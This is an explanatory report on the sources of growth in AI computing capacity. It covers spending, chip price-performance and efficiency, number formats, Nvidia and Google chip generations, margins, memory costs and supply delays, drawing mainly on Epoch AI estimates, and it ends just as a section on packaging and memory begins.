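# What drives growth in effective computing capacity: chips, software efficiency and networking

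## Effective computing capacity and the factors of its growth

Effective computing capacity measures how much useful work computers can do, taking into account both hardware and software. The concept matters most in artificial intelligence (AI), where capacity has been multiplying every year for several reasons. Manufacturers are making more and better AI chips. Engineers are keeping each chip busier and connecting chips into larger machines. Researchers are finding ways to train a model of a given ability with less computation. These factors grow at different rates and require different amounts of money, so a forecast of total capacity, or of how a recession would affect it, has to start by separating them.

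Most of the public figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that compiles data on AI hardware, spending and models. These figures are estimates, often with wide error bars, because chip designers and AI companies disclose only part of what they sell and use.

### Units of speed and work

AI chips, also called accelerators, are processors specialised for the parallel arithmetic of AI models. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* lists Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips as the leading examples.

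The unit of computation is the FLOP (floating-point operation), which is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. FLOP/s measures speed, as the number of these operations per second. People describe the size of a training run in FLOP and the power of a chip in FLOP/s. Multiplying a machine's sustained speed by its running time in seconds gives the total computation. For example, a machine that sustains 10^20 FLOP/s for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, performs about 8.6×10^26 FLOP.

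A chip's speed also means little unless the number format is specified. Chips can store each number in 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits, and Epoch AI notes that halving the precision roughly doubles the number of operations a chip performs per second.

Manufacturers advertise peak speed, the rate a chip would reach if its arithmetic units were never idle. In practice, the units are often idle until data arrives from memory, other chips finish, or software issues the next instruction. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that becomes useful work. A chip with a peak of 2×10^15 operations per second and 40% utilisation delivers 8×10^14.

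To add up chips of different makes, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of shipments, converts them into H100-equivalents (H100e). The H100 is an Nvidia chip, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The conversion divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Each Google TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100e. Because H100e measures only theoretical peak speed, two fleets with the same H100e can do quite different amounts of work if one has slower memory or worse software.

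AI computing work divides into training, which makes a model, and inference, which runs a finished model to produce answers. Companies also use a great deal of computation for experiments that never become a product. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used about half of its computing capacity in 2025 for research and training and the other half for inference. Within the research half, experiments probably used more capacity than the final training runs, at least in 2024. The division matters because a better training method does not directly make inference more efficient, and faster serving software does little to speed up training, except when the training method has the model generate answers as it learns.

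### Stock and flow

A growth figure for computing capacity can refer to the installed stock (all the capacity that exists at a given date) or to new additions (the capacity added during a quarter or a year). The two can grow at different rates, and a cut in spending affects them very differently.

By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e in total, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million of these were running if chips take one quarter to go from delivery to operation, or about 12 million if they take two. The stock tripled during 2025, and that year's additions were 2.7 times those of 2024.

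A tripling to 20 million means that roughly 13 million H100e were added in 2025. If additions stayed at that level, the stock would still grow by 67% in the first year, 40% in the second and 29% in the third, ignoring retirements. Annual chip sales would be flat, but users would have three times as much hardware by the end of the third year.

The most recent estimate of growth in additions is lower than the one for 2025. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, estimates that quarterly additions have grown 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023, when ChatGPT's success led to a rush to buy H100s. An earlier Epoch AI estimate of 3.3× a year, which is still cited, covers the period from 2022 and so includes that rush.

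### Effective compute

Software enters through the notion of effective compute. Imagine a graph with training compute on the horizontal axis, on a logarithmic scale, and a model's ability on the vertical axis. More compute gives more ability, so the line rises to the right. A better training method reaches every level of ability with less compute, and the whole line shifts to the left. On a logarithmic axis, a shift by a fixed distance is a division by a fixed factor. Epoch AI calls this factor the compute efficiency gain, and the definition follows from it:

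> effective compute = compute efficiency gain × training compute

If new methods have an efficiency gain of 3, meaning they need a third of the compute for the same result, a training run of 10^26 FLOP produces a model that would have needed 3×10^26 FLOP with the old methods. The run's effective compute is then 3×10^26 FLOP. This figure is always relative to the methods of some reference date, so only its growth has much meaning. The trend in the gain over the years is called algorithmic efficiency, and it usually includes better training data as well as better algorithms.

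A single multiplier is a simplification because it assumes that the old and new lines are parallel. Some methods help large runs much more than small ones, so the gain depends on the size of the run. Distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, causes a different problem. Epoch AI points out that distillation lets a developer recreate an existing ability with less compute, which looks like a leftward shift, but doesn't let the developer of the largest model reach a higher ability with the same compute. *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), by the safety research organisation Redwood Research, adds that the gain also depends on the skill, since recent methods improved competition programming far more than other domains. Data that companies buy from human workers accumulates with spending, much as chips do, rather than acting as a multiplier.

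### The money identity

With these terms, growth in capacity comes apart into four factors:

> effective capacity = spending × price-performance × utilisation × algorithmic efficiency

Multiplying spending in dollars by peak FLOP/s per dollar gives peak FLOP/s. Multiplying that by utilisation gives the achieved speed, and multiplying again by algorithmic efficiency gives the speed that a user of the older methods would have needed for the same result. One year's spending gives only that year's additions. The installed stock is the sum of every past year's purchases, each calculated at that year's price-performance.

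Some real quantities help. At the end of 2025 the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 1.4×10^12 bit-operations per second, by Epoch AI's estimate; a bit-operation is an operation multiplied by the number of bits in its number format, so this comes to about 1.75×10^11 operations per second in 8-bit format. A billion dollars of chips then has a peak of 1.75×10^20 operations per second. At an assumed utilisation of 40%, over 100 days, those chips perform about 6×10^26 operations. That is a little more than the 5×10^26 FLOP that Epoch AI attributes to the training of Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. (The billion covers the accelerators alone. Servers, cables, buildings and power cost extra.)

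For inference, serving efficiency (the output a trained model yields per chip) takes the place of algorithmic efficiency. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026 estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year while peak 8-bit capacity grew 2.6×, so a factor of nearly 1.8 came from something other than growth in peak capacity.

### Multiplying growth rates

When a total is the product of its parts, its growth factor is the product of their growth factors, so percentage growth rates can't be added. If spending grows 70% a year and price-performance grows 49%, their product grows by a factor of 1.7 × 1.49 = 2.53 a year. That is growth of 153%, compared with the 119% you would get by adding the two rates.

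Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, which makes it possible to state what share of the growth each factor supplies. They also give the doubling time. For a yearly growth factor *g*,

> doubling time in years = ln 2 / ln *g*

so a factor of 2.5 gives 0.693 / 0.916 = 0.76 years, or about nine months.

The 1.7 and the 1.49 are measured rates. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* reports that capital expenditure at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle has grown by about 70% a year since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, which is the 1.7. The 1.49 is Epoch AI's figure for growth in performance per dollar across all AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025. For algorithmic efficiency, the table uses 3× a year, at the low end of the central estimates.

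| Factor | Growth per year | Base-10 logarithm | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler spending | 1.7× | 0.23 | 16 months |
| Price-performance | 1.49× | 0.17 | 21 months |
| **Product: new hardware** | **2.53×** | **0.40** | **9 months** |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3× | 0.48 | 8 months |
| **Product: effective compute for training** | **7.6×** | **0.88** | **4 months** |

Multiplying growth in spending by growth in price-performance gives almost exactly the 2.5× a year that Epoch AI measures for new additions. Spending accounts for 57% of that growth and price-performance for 43%. When a 3× annual gain in algorithmic efficiency is included, it accounts for more than half of the total. This share depends on an uncertain estimate, since the Epoch AI researcher who surveyed the evidence favours about 10× a year and would not be surprised by anything from 2× to 50×.

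The match between 2.53 and 2.5 is also partly luck. Hyperscaler capital expenditure pays for warehouses and office buildings as well as chips. It also leaves out other buyers' spending, since the five companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Company accounts are in current dollars, while the 1.49 is adjusted for inflation; the current-dollar figure is 1.45, which lowers the product to 2.47. The 90% interval on price-performance, from 1.36 to 1.66, would by itself put the product anywhere between 2.3 and 2.8. The periods only partly overlap, and a building paid for this year may house chips bought two years later. The calculation also omits utilisation, which amounts to assuming that it stayed constant. The example therefore supports the identity as a rough guide, accurate to perhaps a few tenths, which is too imprecise to measure small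 changes in the growth rate.

Even so, the identity can be used to estimate what would happen if spending stopped growing. If annual spending stayed at its 2025 level, when 13 million H100e were added, and price-performance kept improving at 1.49× a year, the stock would double in the first year and grow by about 74% in the second and 63% in the third. Its growth rate would continue to fall towards 49%. Epoch AI also notes that the stock can keep growing for years under flat spending. The calculation assumes that chips would keep improving at the old pace after their designers' revenue stopped growing, which is far from certain.

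The identity gives larger numbers for single training runs. Redwood Research multiplied growth in spending on the largest runs, about 2.6× a year, by growth in FLOP per dollar, 1.35× a year, to get 3.5× a year for training compute. Redwood's best guess for algorithmic gains, which has no strong method behind it, is 4.5× a year, and including it brings growth in effective compute to about 16× a year. Most of the gap between this and the 7.6× in the table comes from the higher algorithmic rate and the focus on the largest runs, where spending has risen faster than in the industry as a whole.

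### The physical identity

One can split training compute without mentioning money:

> training compute = speed per unit of chip area × chip area produced × share of chips used in one run × training time

Multiplying the first two factors gives the computing capacity that factories produce in a year. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a 2025 projection that accompanies a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, projects that in its final year factories will produce the area of 25 million H100-sized chips, with each such area 2.4 times as fast as an H100. This adds 60 million H100e to the existing 40 million, bringing the stock to 100 million. Multiplying the stock by utilisation and algorithmic efficiency then gives effective compute, as in the money version.

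The two identities describe the same chips, but each obscures something that is clear in the other. In the money version, the price of a chip includes the designer's profit. According to Epoch AI's figures for late 2025, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought about 5.9 times the peak speed of a dollar spent on an H100, while a dollar spent on Nvidia's newer GB300 bought 2.3 times. Part of that difference arises because Google pays its manufacturing partners close to cost, while Nvidia's customers pay Nvidia's margin. If Nvidia halved its prices, measured price-performance would rise sharply even though the chips had not changed, and higher prices in a shortage could lower it. A price cut of this kind can happen only once, so it should not be included in a long-run growth rate. The money version also has spending turn into chips on demand, although a memory factory can take years to build.

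The physical version shows those factory limits but doesn't explain why anyone would pay to run the factories at full capacity. In a downturn, chip area produced would fall because buyers cancelled orders, which the identity doesn't predict. It does show that some growth comes from factors with a ceiling. The share of chips in one run, for example, cannot exceed 100%. A similar limit applies to companies. Epoch AI considers two leading developers that together start with 20% of the world's AI computing capacity and quadruple their own every year while the world's stock triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five, after which they can grow no faster than the factories do.

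### More chips, longer runs, faster chips

Epoch AI has split the growth in training compute for the largest models trained since 2018 into three physical components. It fitted a separate exponential trend to each component and resampled the models 500 times to get ranges. The number of chips per run grew by 1.69× a year (10th to 90th percentile range 1.5 to 1.91), the length of runs by 1.53× (1.37 to 1.71), and the speed of each chip by 1.41× (1.36 to 1.48). Total training compute grew by 4.17× a year. The three components multiply to only about 3.6×, and Epoch AI attributes the shortfall to different models lacking different figures. When it used only models with all three figures, the product grew by 4.27× a year.

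On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third, and faster chips for a little over a quarter. The ranking shifts somewhat with the sample, and among the top five models, more chips account for nearly half. Epoch AI left out a fourth component, utilisation, because only 22 models had usable figures, and among those it rose by about 1.1× a year, with a range that includes no change.

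These figures are trends in what the largest developers did, and the newer Epoch AI dashboard shows the total rising somewhat faster, at 5× a year since 2020. Both rates are well above the 2.5× a year at which new capacity is growing. The difference must come from runs that last longer or use a larger share of the chips, and neither can grow indefinitely. At 1.53× a year, the length of a run would grow from 100 days to more than two years in five years, and the methods used in a run that long would be badly out of date by its end. Redwood Research expects runs to stop lengthening for about this reason, because the faster methods improve, the more a developer loses by staying committed to a long run. If run length stayed fixed, the two hardware trends in Epoch AI's split would multiply training compute by about 2.4 a year, and its doubling time would rise from about six months to nearly ten.

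## Chip performance per dollar and per watt

Designers can repeat some ways of fitting more arithmetic into a chip far more often than others. Manufacturers have shrunk the transistor dozens of times, but a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers happens only once. Measured growth in price-performance includes both kinds of gain, so forecasters who extrapolate it need to know roughly how much came from each.

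### Smaller transistors and the end of free speed

A transistor is an electrical switch, and a modern AI chip contains more than a hundred billion of them. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised the period to two years, or growth of 41% a year, and this version is known as Moore's law. Chip designers can use the extra transistors to add arithmetic units, which suits AI models because most of their computation is multiplications that can run at the same time.

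Until the mid-2000s, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out why in 1974. The power a transistor uses in switching follows

> power ∝ capacitance × voltage² × frequency

Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor *k* and lower the voltage by the same factor. Capacitance falls by *k*, the square of the voltage falls by *k*², and the transistor can switch *k* times as often. Power per transistor therefore falls by *k*². The same area holds *k*² times as many transistors, so the chip's total power stays the same. With *k* = 1.4, each generation brought twice as many transistors, running 40% faster, for the same power.

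This pattern, Dennard scaling, broke down because voltage could not keep falling. At very low voltages a transistor leaks current even when it is off. If voltage and frequency stay fixed, power per transistor falls only by a factor of *k*, so a chip with *k*² times as many transistors uses *k* times as much power. Chip makers stopped raising clock speeds much and added parallel units instead, which produced more heat. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) compiles specifications for 102 of Nvidia's data-centre chips. The rated power of the fastest chip rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 watts in 2025.

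### Matrix units and multi-die packages

Specialisation replaced much of the gain that Dennard scaling had provided. An ordinary GPU core performs one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. In 2017 Nvidia added tensor cores, circuits that multiply small matrices directly. In a single cycle, the first version could multiply two 4×4 matrices of 16-bit numbers and add a third, which takes 64 multiply-and-add steps. Fetching and scheduling each instruction takes energy and chip area, and a tensor core spreads that overhead over 64 steps. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that 16-bit hardware and tensor cores together raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold.

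Later tensor cores handle larger matrices, so this approach can still produce some gains. But replacing general-purpose circuits with matrix circuits stops helping once few general-purpose circuits remain. Nvidia has already cut much of its chips' capacity for 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations use and AI does not. Its chips' 64-bit speed peaked with the H100 in 2022, and AMD's competing MI355X is now about 63 times as fast as Nvidia's B300 in that format.

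Another route is to put more silicon in each package. For years, Nvidia's largest dies (single pieces of silicon) have been about 800 square millimetres, close to the largest area that circuit-printing machines can expose at once. The chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia's Blackwell generation stayed on a 4-nanometre process, like Hopper before it, because TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the chips, had problems with its first 3-nanometre process. Without smaller transistors, Nvidia joined two full-size dies and sold them as one chip.

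Designers can keep adding dies to a package, but this raises speed per chip much more than speed per dollar or per watt. Two dies are twice as fast as one, but they need roughly twice the power and their silicon costs roughly twice as much. Speed per dollar and per watt therefore barely improve, except through savings on packaging and on the links between chips. When packages are getting bigger, growth in speed per chip overstates technical progress.

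### Number formats

Shorter number formats have produced the largest of the limited gains. A number with fewer bits takes up less memory and wiring and needs a smaller circuit to multiply it, so each halving of the bits roughly doubles the speed. The three halvings from 32 bits to 4 increase speed about eightfold.

"Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, is the claim that AI chips became 1,000 times faster in the eight years to 2024, or about 138% faster each year. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that the comparison starts with a 16-bit speed, 19 trillion operations per second on the P100 chip, and ends with a 4-bit speed, 20,000 trillion on the B200. The B200 figure also assumes sparsity, a feature that doubles the nominal speed when half the numbers in a matrix are zeros in a set pattern, which they often are not. Going from 16 bits to 4 doubles the speed twice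 and sparsity doubles it again, for a combined factor of eight. Without that factor, the improvement is about 130-fold, or 84% a year, and part of that comes from tensor cores and the B200's second die.

Part of the measured gain in performance per dollar also comes from lower-precision number formats. According to Epoch AI, the H100 (2022) delivers 17 times as much computation per dollar as the P100 (2016), at launch prices of $34,000 and $5,700. That figure compares the H100's 8-bit speed with the P100's 16-bit speed. With both chips at 16 bits, the gain is about ninefold, which lowers the annual growth rate from 60% to 43%.

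Further halvings of number length are difficult. A 4-bit number can take only 16 different values, and a 2-bit number only four. Even if models tolerated 1-bit arithmetic throughout, the two halvings from 4 bits to 1 would give one more factor of four, and no further halving would be possible. The practical limit probably comes sooner, because short formats lose accuracy and the conversion methods that limit the loss add work. Epoch AI judges that developers had captured most of the easy gains by 2025.

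Nvidia has increased the gain from shorter number formats by giving them a larger part of each chip. By Nvidia's specifications, its newest chip, Rubin, performs 4×10^15 operations per second at 16 bits, 17.5×10^15 at 8 bits and 35×10^15 at 4 bits. Going from 16 to 8 bits multiplies its speed by 4.4 instead of the usual two. Like the sacrifice of 64-bit arithmetic, this trade can continue only until no chip area is left to reallocate.

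When Epoch AI introduced its hardware database, it estimated that raw operations per second grew about 20% a year, counting the gains from tensor cores and shorter number formats separately. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found 36% a year at 16 bits. Del Sozzo and colleagues get 62% at 16 bits because they treat ordinary cores and tensor cores as one series, reasoning that the two compete for the same chip area. Their method describes what buyers received better than Epoch AI's does. For predicting the next decade, though, the lower figures deserve more weight than they usually get, because the jump to tensor cores has already happened.

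### The rate per dollar

Price-performance is currently estimated to have grown 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, but the growth was uneven. Epoch AI finds that it grew only 6% a year from early 2023 to mid-2024, then came close to doubling every year. Hardly any of this growth came from individual chips becoming better value. The H100's price fell only from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, while buyers moved to Blackwell chips, which rose from 20% of spending in the last quarter of 2024 to 79% a year later. A dollar spent on Blackwell chips bought 1.7 to 2.3 times as much peak speed as a dollar spent on an H100 at its 2025 price.

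US export limits also had a small effect on average performance per dollar. The H20, a version of the H100 that Nvidia slowed down so it could be sold in China, offered less than a third of the H100's performance per dollar. It lowered the world average by about 7% in the second quarter of 2024. By the end of 2025 the H20 had dropped out of the sales figures, which raised the average slightly without any technical improvement.

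Epoch AI previously estimated that performance per dollar grew 37% a year. Over ten years, that rate multiplies performance per dollar by 23, while the newer estimate of 49% multiplies it by 54. The older method took leading data-centre chips at their release dates and counted each once, however many were sold. Epoch AI priced chips at one-eighth of the cost of a complete eight-chip Nvidia server, including the processor, cables and casing, and adjusted for inflation with a producer price index for the data industry. The newer method uses the price of the chip module alone, adjusts for inflation with the consumer price index, and weights every chip by what buyers spent on it each quarter. It also includes chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, priced at roughly what they cost to procure.

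The two methods measure different things, and neither is wrong. The older one better reflects the price of a working machine and how fast designers improve their best product. The newer one reflects what buyers worldwide actually purchased, but it covers only three years and ends just after Blackwell became dominant, which makes improvement look faster. The older estimate lies just inside the newer one's 90% interval.

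| Estimate | What it covers | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman (2024), in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* | Epoch AI's estimate of October 2024 | 30% | 2.6 years |
| Epoch AI, older method | Leading chips at release, with a share of the server | 37% | 2.2 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre chips, 2007–2025, at 16 bits | 41% | 2.0 years |
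| Epoch AI, newer method | All major AI chips sold, 2023–2025, weighted by spending | 49% | 1.7 years |

Del Sozzo and colleagues used prices in current dollars, and adjusting for inflation would raise their 41% by two or three points. They also had to drop about a third of their chips because those had no published price. In their data, the fastest chip of each year improves more quickly than other chips, but its price also rises more quickly. Its speed grows by 69% a year and its price by 23%, so its performance per dollar grows by 37%.

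The newer Epoch AI series counts bit-operations, so a 4-bit operation counts half as much as an 8-bit one, but this only partly removes the gain that comes from using a shorter format. The series lists the GB300, the Blackwell chip with the largest share of spending in late 2025, at roughly 200 times the performance of the P100. That is about what its 4-bit speed gives, while its 8-bit speed gives only about 120 times. A company that trains its models at 8 bits therefore got much less from the GB300 than the series suggests. Scoring the chip by its 8-bit speed would lower the average for the end of 2025 by about a fifth.

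### The rate per watt

Energy efficiency has grown at a similar pace. Rahman (2024), in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, put the H100 at 1.4×10^12 16-bit operations per second per watt. Growth of 40% a year doubles efficiency about every two years. For complete machines, *Trends in AI Supercomputers (2025)* measured slightly slower growth in performance per watt, at 34% a year, and attributed almost all of it to better chips, with little from better cooling or power supply. Over the same period, the power needs of the leading machines doubled every year.

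Epoch AI notes that performance per dollar and performance per watt have risen at almost the same rate, so the rated power of the chips each dollar buys has stayed roughly flat. Electricity demand therefore grows almost in proportion to spending on chips. Epoch AI estimates that an AI data centre typically draws about twice the combined rated power of its chips, once servers, networking and cooling are included.

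### Three Nvidia generations and a Google chip

Nvidia's last three chip generations are Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin. Rubin moves to a 3-nanometre process and has 336 billion transistors across two dies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. It is already shipping in volume, at more than 1,000 racks or about 72,000 chips a month, according to a Korean news report, *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026). The Google chip in the comparison is Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* lists 42.5×10^18 operations per second for a group of 9,216 Ironwood chips, which works out to 4.6×10^15 per chip.

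Speeds are the best-documented part of the comparison. Nvidia assumes sparsity in its headline figure for Rubin, 50×10^15 operations per second at 4 bits, so the table uses the figure without sparsity.

Prices are much less certain. Those for the B300 (the GB300 without its companion processor) and Rubin come from a Morgan Stanley estimate of rack costs, reported in Mujtaba's *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge*. The bank estimates that the 72 chips in a Blackwell rack cost about $2.5 million and those in a Rubin rack almost $4 million. The estimate lists memory separately, and it is unclear whether the chip price already includes it. The low end of each range below is therefore based on the chip price alone, and the high end adds the cost of all the rack's memory. The Ironwood price comes from Longport's *SemiAnalysis in-depth interpretation of TPU*, which describes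 a sale of about 400,000 chips to the AI company Anthropic for about $10 billion.

Power ratings for the newest chips are uncertain too. The only range for Rubin comes from AgentWiki, a weak source. The table uses the B300's rating for Ironwood because, according to XPU.pub, a site that covers processors, Ironwood needs about as much power as Blackwell.

| | H100 (2022) | B300 (2025) | Rubin (2026) | Ironwood (2025) |
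|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit speed (10^15 per second) | 2.0 | 4.5 | 17.5 | 4.6 |
| Peak 4-bit speed (10^15 per second) | none | 14 | 35 | none |
| Rated power (watts) | 700 | 1,100 | 1,800–2,300 | about 1,100 |
| Price | $26,000 | $35,000–40,000 | $55,000–82,000 | about $25,000 |
| 8-bit speed per dollar (10^9 per second) | 76 | 113–130 | 213–318 | 184 |
| 8-bit speed per watt (10^12 per second) | 2.8 | 4.1 | 7.6–9.7 | 4.2 |

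Rubin, which comes about a year after the B300, gives 1.9 to 2.5 times its performance per dollar at 8 bits, and a similar multiple per watt. The B300's own gain in performance per watt over the H100 was only about 45% over three years. Over the four years from the H100 to Rubin, efficiency rose by 28% to 36% a year, close to the long-run trend or slightly below it. Blackwell looks like a slow step and Rubin a fast one, so a trend fitted to either alone would be misleading.

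Rubin improves much less on the B300 at 16 bits than at 8. If the B300's 16-bit speed is half its 8-bit speed, as is usual, Rubin is 1.8 times as fast at 16 bits, and it costs at least 1.6 times as much. Its 16-bit performance per dollar is between 14% below and 13% above the B300's, depending on how one treats the memory, and its performance per watt is about the same. So nearly all of Rubin's improvement at 8 bits came from giving more of the chip to short formats, a kind of gain that runs out. Buyers get very little from the new generation unless they have moved their work to 8 or 4 bits.

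Nvidia's plan for a 100-megawatt data centre includes 40,000 Rubin chips, or 2.5 kilowatts per chip for the whole site. That is less than the 3.6 to 4.6 kilowatts estimated by doubling the chips' rated power, so the plan probably keeps the chips below their maximum draw. The peak speeds on the specification sheet may therefore not be available all at once.

Google has since announced an eighth generation in two versions, TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i for inference. NAND Research, an analyst firm, lists a 2-nanometre process for both, with 4-bit speeds of 12.6×10^15 operations per second for the 8t and 10.1×10^15 for the 8i. Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* claims 80% better performance per dollar for the 8i than for the previous generation, Ironwood. ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* reports that Google also claims twice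 Ironwood's performance per watt for both versions. Ironwood had no 4-bit format, so some of the claimed gain may come from halving the bits used per number, a step Nvidia took a generation earlier.

### Production cost and the seller's margin

Most of the price of an Nvidia B200 chip is Nvidia's gross margin. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates that margin at about 80%, which implies a price of around $32,000. High-bandwidth memory costs $2,900, and advanced packaging, which joins the dies and memory, costs $1,100. The dies that do the arithmetic account for less than 15% of the $6,400 production cost.

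That last figure can be checked from the price of a wafer, the 30-centimetre disc on which TSMC prints the dies. Epoch AI assumes that a finished wafer costs $17,000 and that about 60% of its dies work. A wafer has room for roughly 64 dies of 800 square millimetres, so about 38 are usable, at about $450 each. Two cost about $900, or 14% of the total. Packaging failures add a little more, because the dies and memory in a failed package are lost too.

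The 80% margin overstates Nvidia's profit, because the cost estimate leaves out research, chip design and software, and because Nvidia sells most Blackwell chips inside larger systems, where margins are probably lower. Still, if Nvidia sold the B200 at its production cost, performance per dollar would rise fivefold, as much as in four years of technical progress at 49% a year. Falling margins could not contribute more than this, and would in practice contribute less, because a company that sold at cost could not pay for the next design.

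Competition has already lowered some chip prices. The Decoder reports that OpenAI saved about 30% on its Nvidia chips because it could credibly have bought TPUs instead. A 30% discount raises performance per dollar by 43%, nearly as much as a year of improvement at the recent rate. Price also matters in SemiAnalysis's measurements of chips serving a model to users. At 20 tokens (word fragments) per second for each user, an Ironwood TPU produced only about 5% more output than an Nvidia B200, but 50% more output per dollar. Almost all of the advantage per dollar came from a lower hourly cost, and a good part of that lower cost reflects which companies take a profit margin on the chip.

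Profit can also shift from chipmakers to their suppliers without lowering prices for buyers. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of the component cost of AI chips rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while the share for arithmetic dies stayed at 13–14%. Total spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's figures for what buyers paid are about $120 billion and $196 billion, so components rose from 18% of the price to 27%. The two sets of figures don't cover exactly the same chips, and makers buy parts before they sell chips, which inflates the share when output is growing. An increase is still plausible because memory has become so scarce.

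Rubin faces more pressure from memory costs. Mujtaba cites a warning from the research firm Bernstein that the newest high-bandwidth memory will triple in price to $53 per gigabyte. Rubin carries 288 gigabytes, so its memory alone would cost about $15,000, more than twice the full production cost of a B200. Nvidia can absorb this cost or pass it on to buyers. Either way, an analyst who looked only at prices would mistake a memory shortage for slower technical progress.

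### The long record and the limits ahead

The economist William Nordhaus compiled the best-known long series on the cost of computing. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) estimates that performance has improved on manual calculation by a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion, depending on the measure. Progress continued through mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits, and accelerated sharply around the Second World War. A later series by the research group AI Impacts, which Epoch AI cites, shows performance per dollar for ordinary processors doubling every 2.3 years, or growing 35% a year.

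The recent rate of improvement in AI chips is good but not extraordinary compared with this record. Even Nvidia's fastest chips, whose 16-bit speed has grown 69% a year, have improved slightly more slowly than Intel's desktop processors did in the late 1990s, when Dennard scaling still worked. This comparison is evidence against the idea that AI has made hardware progress permanently faster. It is also evidence against predictions that progress will soon stop, because engineers have faced many such predictions and found another way to improve chips each time.

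Chips are still far from the efficiency limit set by fundamental physics. At room temperature, erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3×10^-21 joules (Landauer's limit). The H100 uses about 7×10^-13 joules per 16-bit operation, roughly 250 million times as much. Even if each operation erased several thousand bits, the H100 would still use tens of thousands of times the minimum energy. Silicon transistors will almost certainly stop improving long before they reach that limit, because their parts are already only tens of atoms across and their voltage can't fall much further.

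Cost is the more pressing reason to expect a slowdown. Blackwell was a new generation built without smaller transistors, and Rubin's smaller transistors left 16-bit performance per dollar almost unchanged. Arithmetic dies make up only about an eighth of component cost, so cheaper transistors save little unless memory also gets cheaper. Memory bandwidth per dollar has grown by less than 8% a year in Del Sozzo and colleagues' data. Each reduction in transistor size also requires more research, and therefore more funding, than the last.

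Dies make up a small share of a chip's final price, so even a much more expensive manufacturing process could pay for itself. Doubling the cost of the B200's dies would add about $900 to a $32,000 chip. Google's move to 2 nanometres suggests that buyers still find newer processes worth the extra cost. Nvidia's margin is large enough for it to keep cutting prices for some years if competitors force it to.

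The evidence fits a gradual slowdown better than a sudden stop. Shorter number formats and reallocating chip area may keep improving performance for one or two more chip generations. After that, growth would depend on smaller transistors, better packaging, cheaper memory and lower profit margins. Growth of 30% to 40% a year, in line with the long-run record and the older Epoch AI estimate, is a safer assumption for the 2030s than 49%. At 35%, a dollar would buy 20 times as much computing after ten years, compared with 54 times at 49%.

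## The supply of chips and the money that buys them

Better chips account for less than half of the growth in new computing capacity. The rest comes from buyers spending more and factories making more chips. Spending and production don't always grow at the same rate, because a company can raise its budget in a quarter, while a new chip factory takes years to build.

### From wafer to working chip

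TSMC makes the logic (arithmetic) dies and does the advanced packaging. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI assumes that TSMC finishes the wafer about 10 weeks before the chip is sold, with a plausible range of 8 to 14 weeks. This doesn't include the time TSMC spends processing the wafer. Testing the wafer and cutting it into dies take one to four weeks, and packaging, assembly and final tests take about eight more. The memory has to be on hand when packaging starts.

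The buyer still has to install the chip in a server and connect it. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that this took about three months, and later that year said it took weeks. A chip can therefore be in use three to six months after its die is finished, if every supplier has spare capacity and a building with power is ready.

Adding capacity takes much longer. The table combines Epoch AI's estimates of both delays with the state of supply in 2026.

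| Step | Delay for one chip | Time to add capacity | Supply in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | Finished 8–14 weeks before sale | 2 years to upgrade a factory, 4–5 to build one | Tightening |
| Memory | Committed 8–16 weeks before sale | Years | Sold out |
| Packaging | Begins 6–10 weeks before sale | TSMC nearly doubled capacity during 2025 | Easier than in early 2025 |
| Server installation | Weeks to 3 months | Varies | Varies by company |
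| Data centre | Must already exist | 1–3.6 years to reach a gigawatt | Large sites opening in phases |
| Power plant and grid | Must already exist | 2–3 years for a large plant | Tightening in the US |

### Packaging, memory and logic

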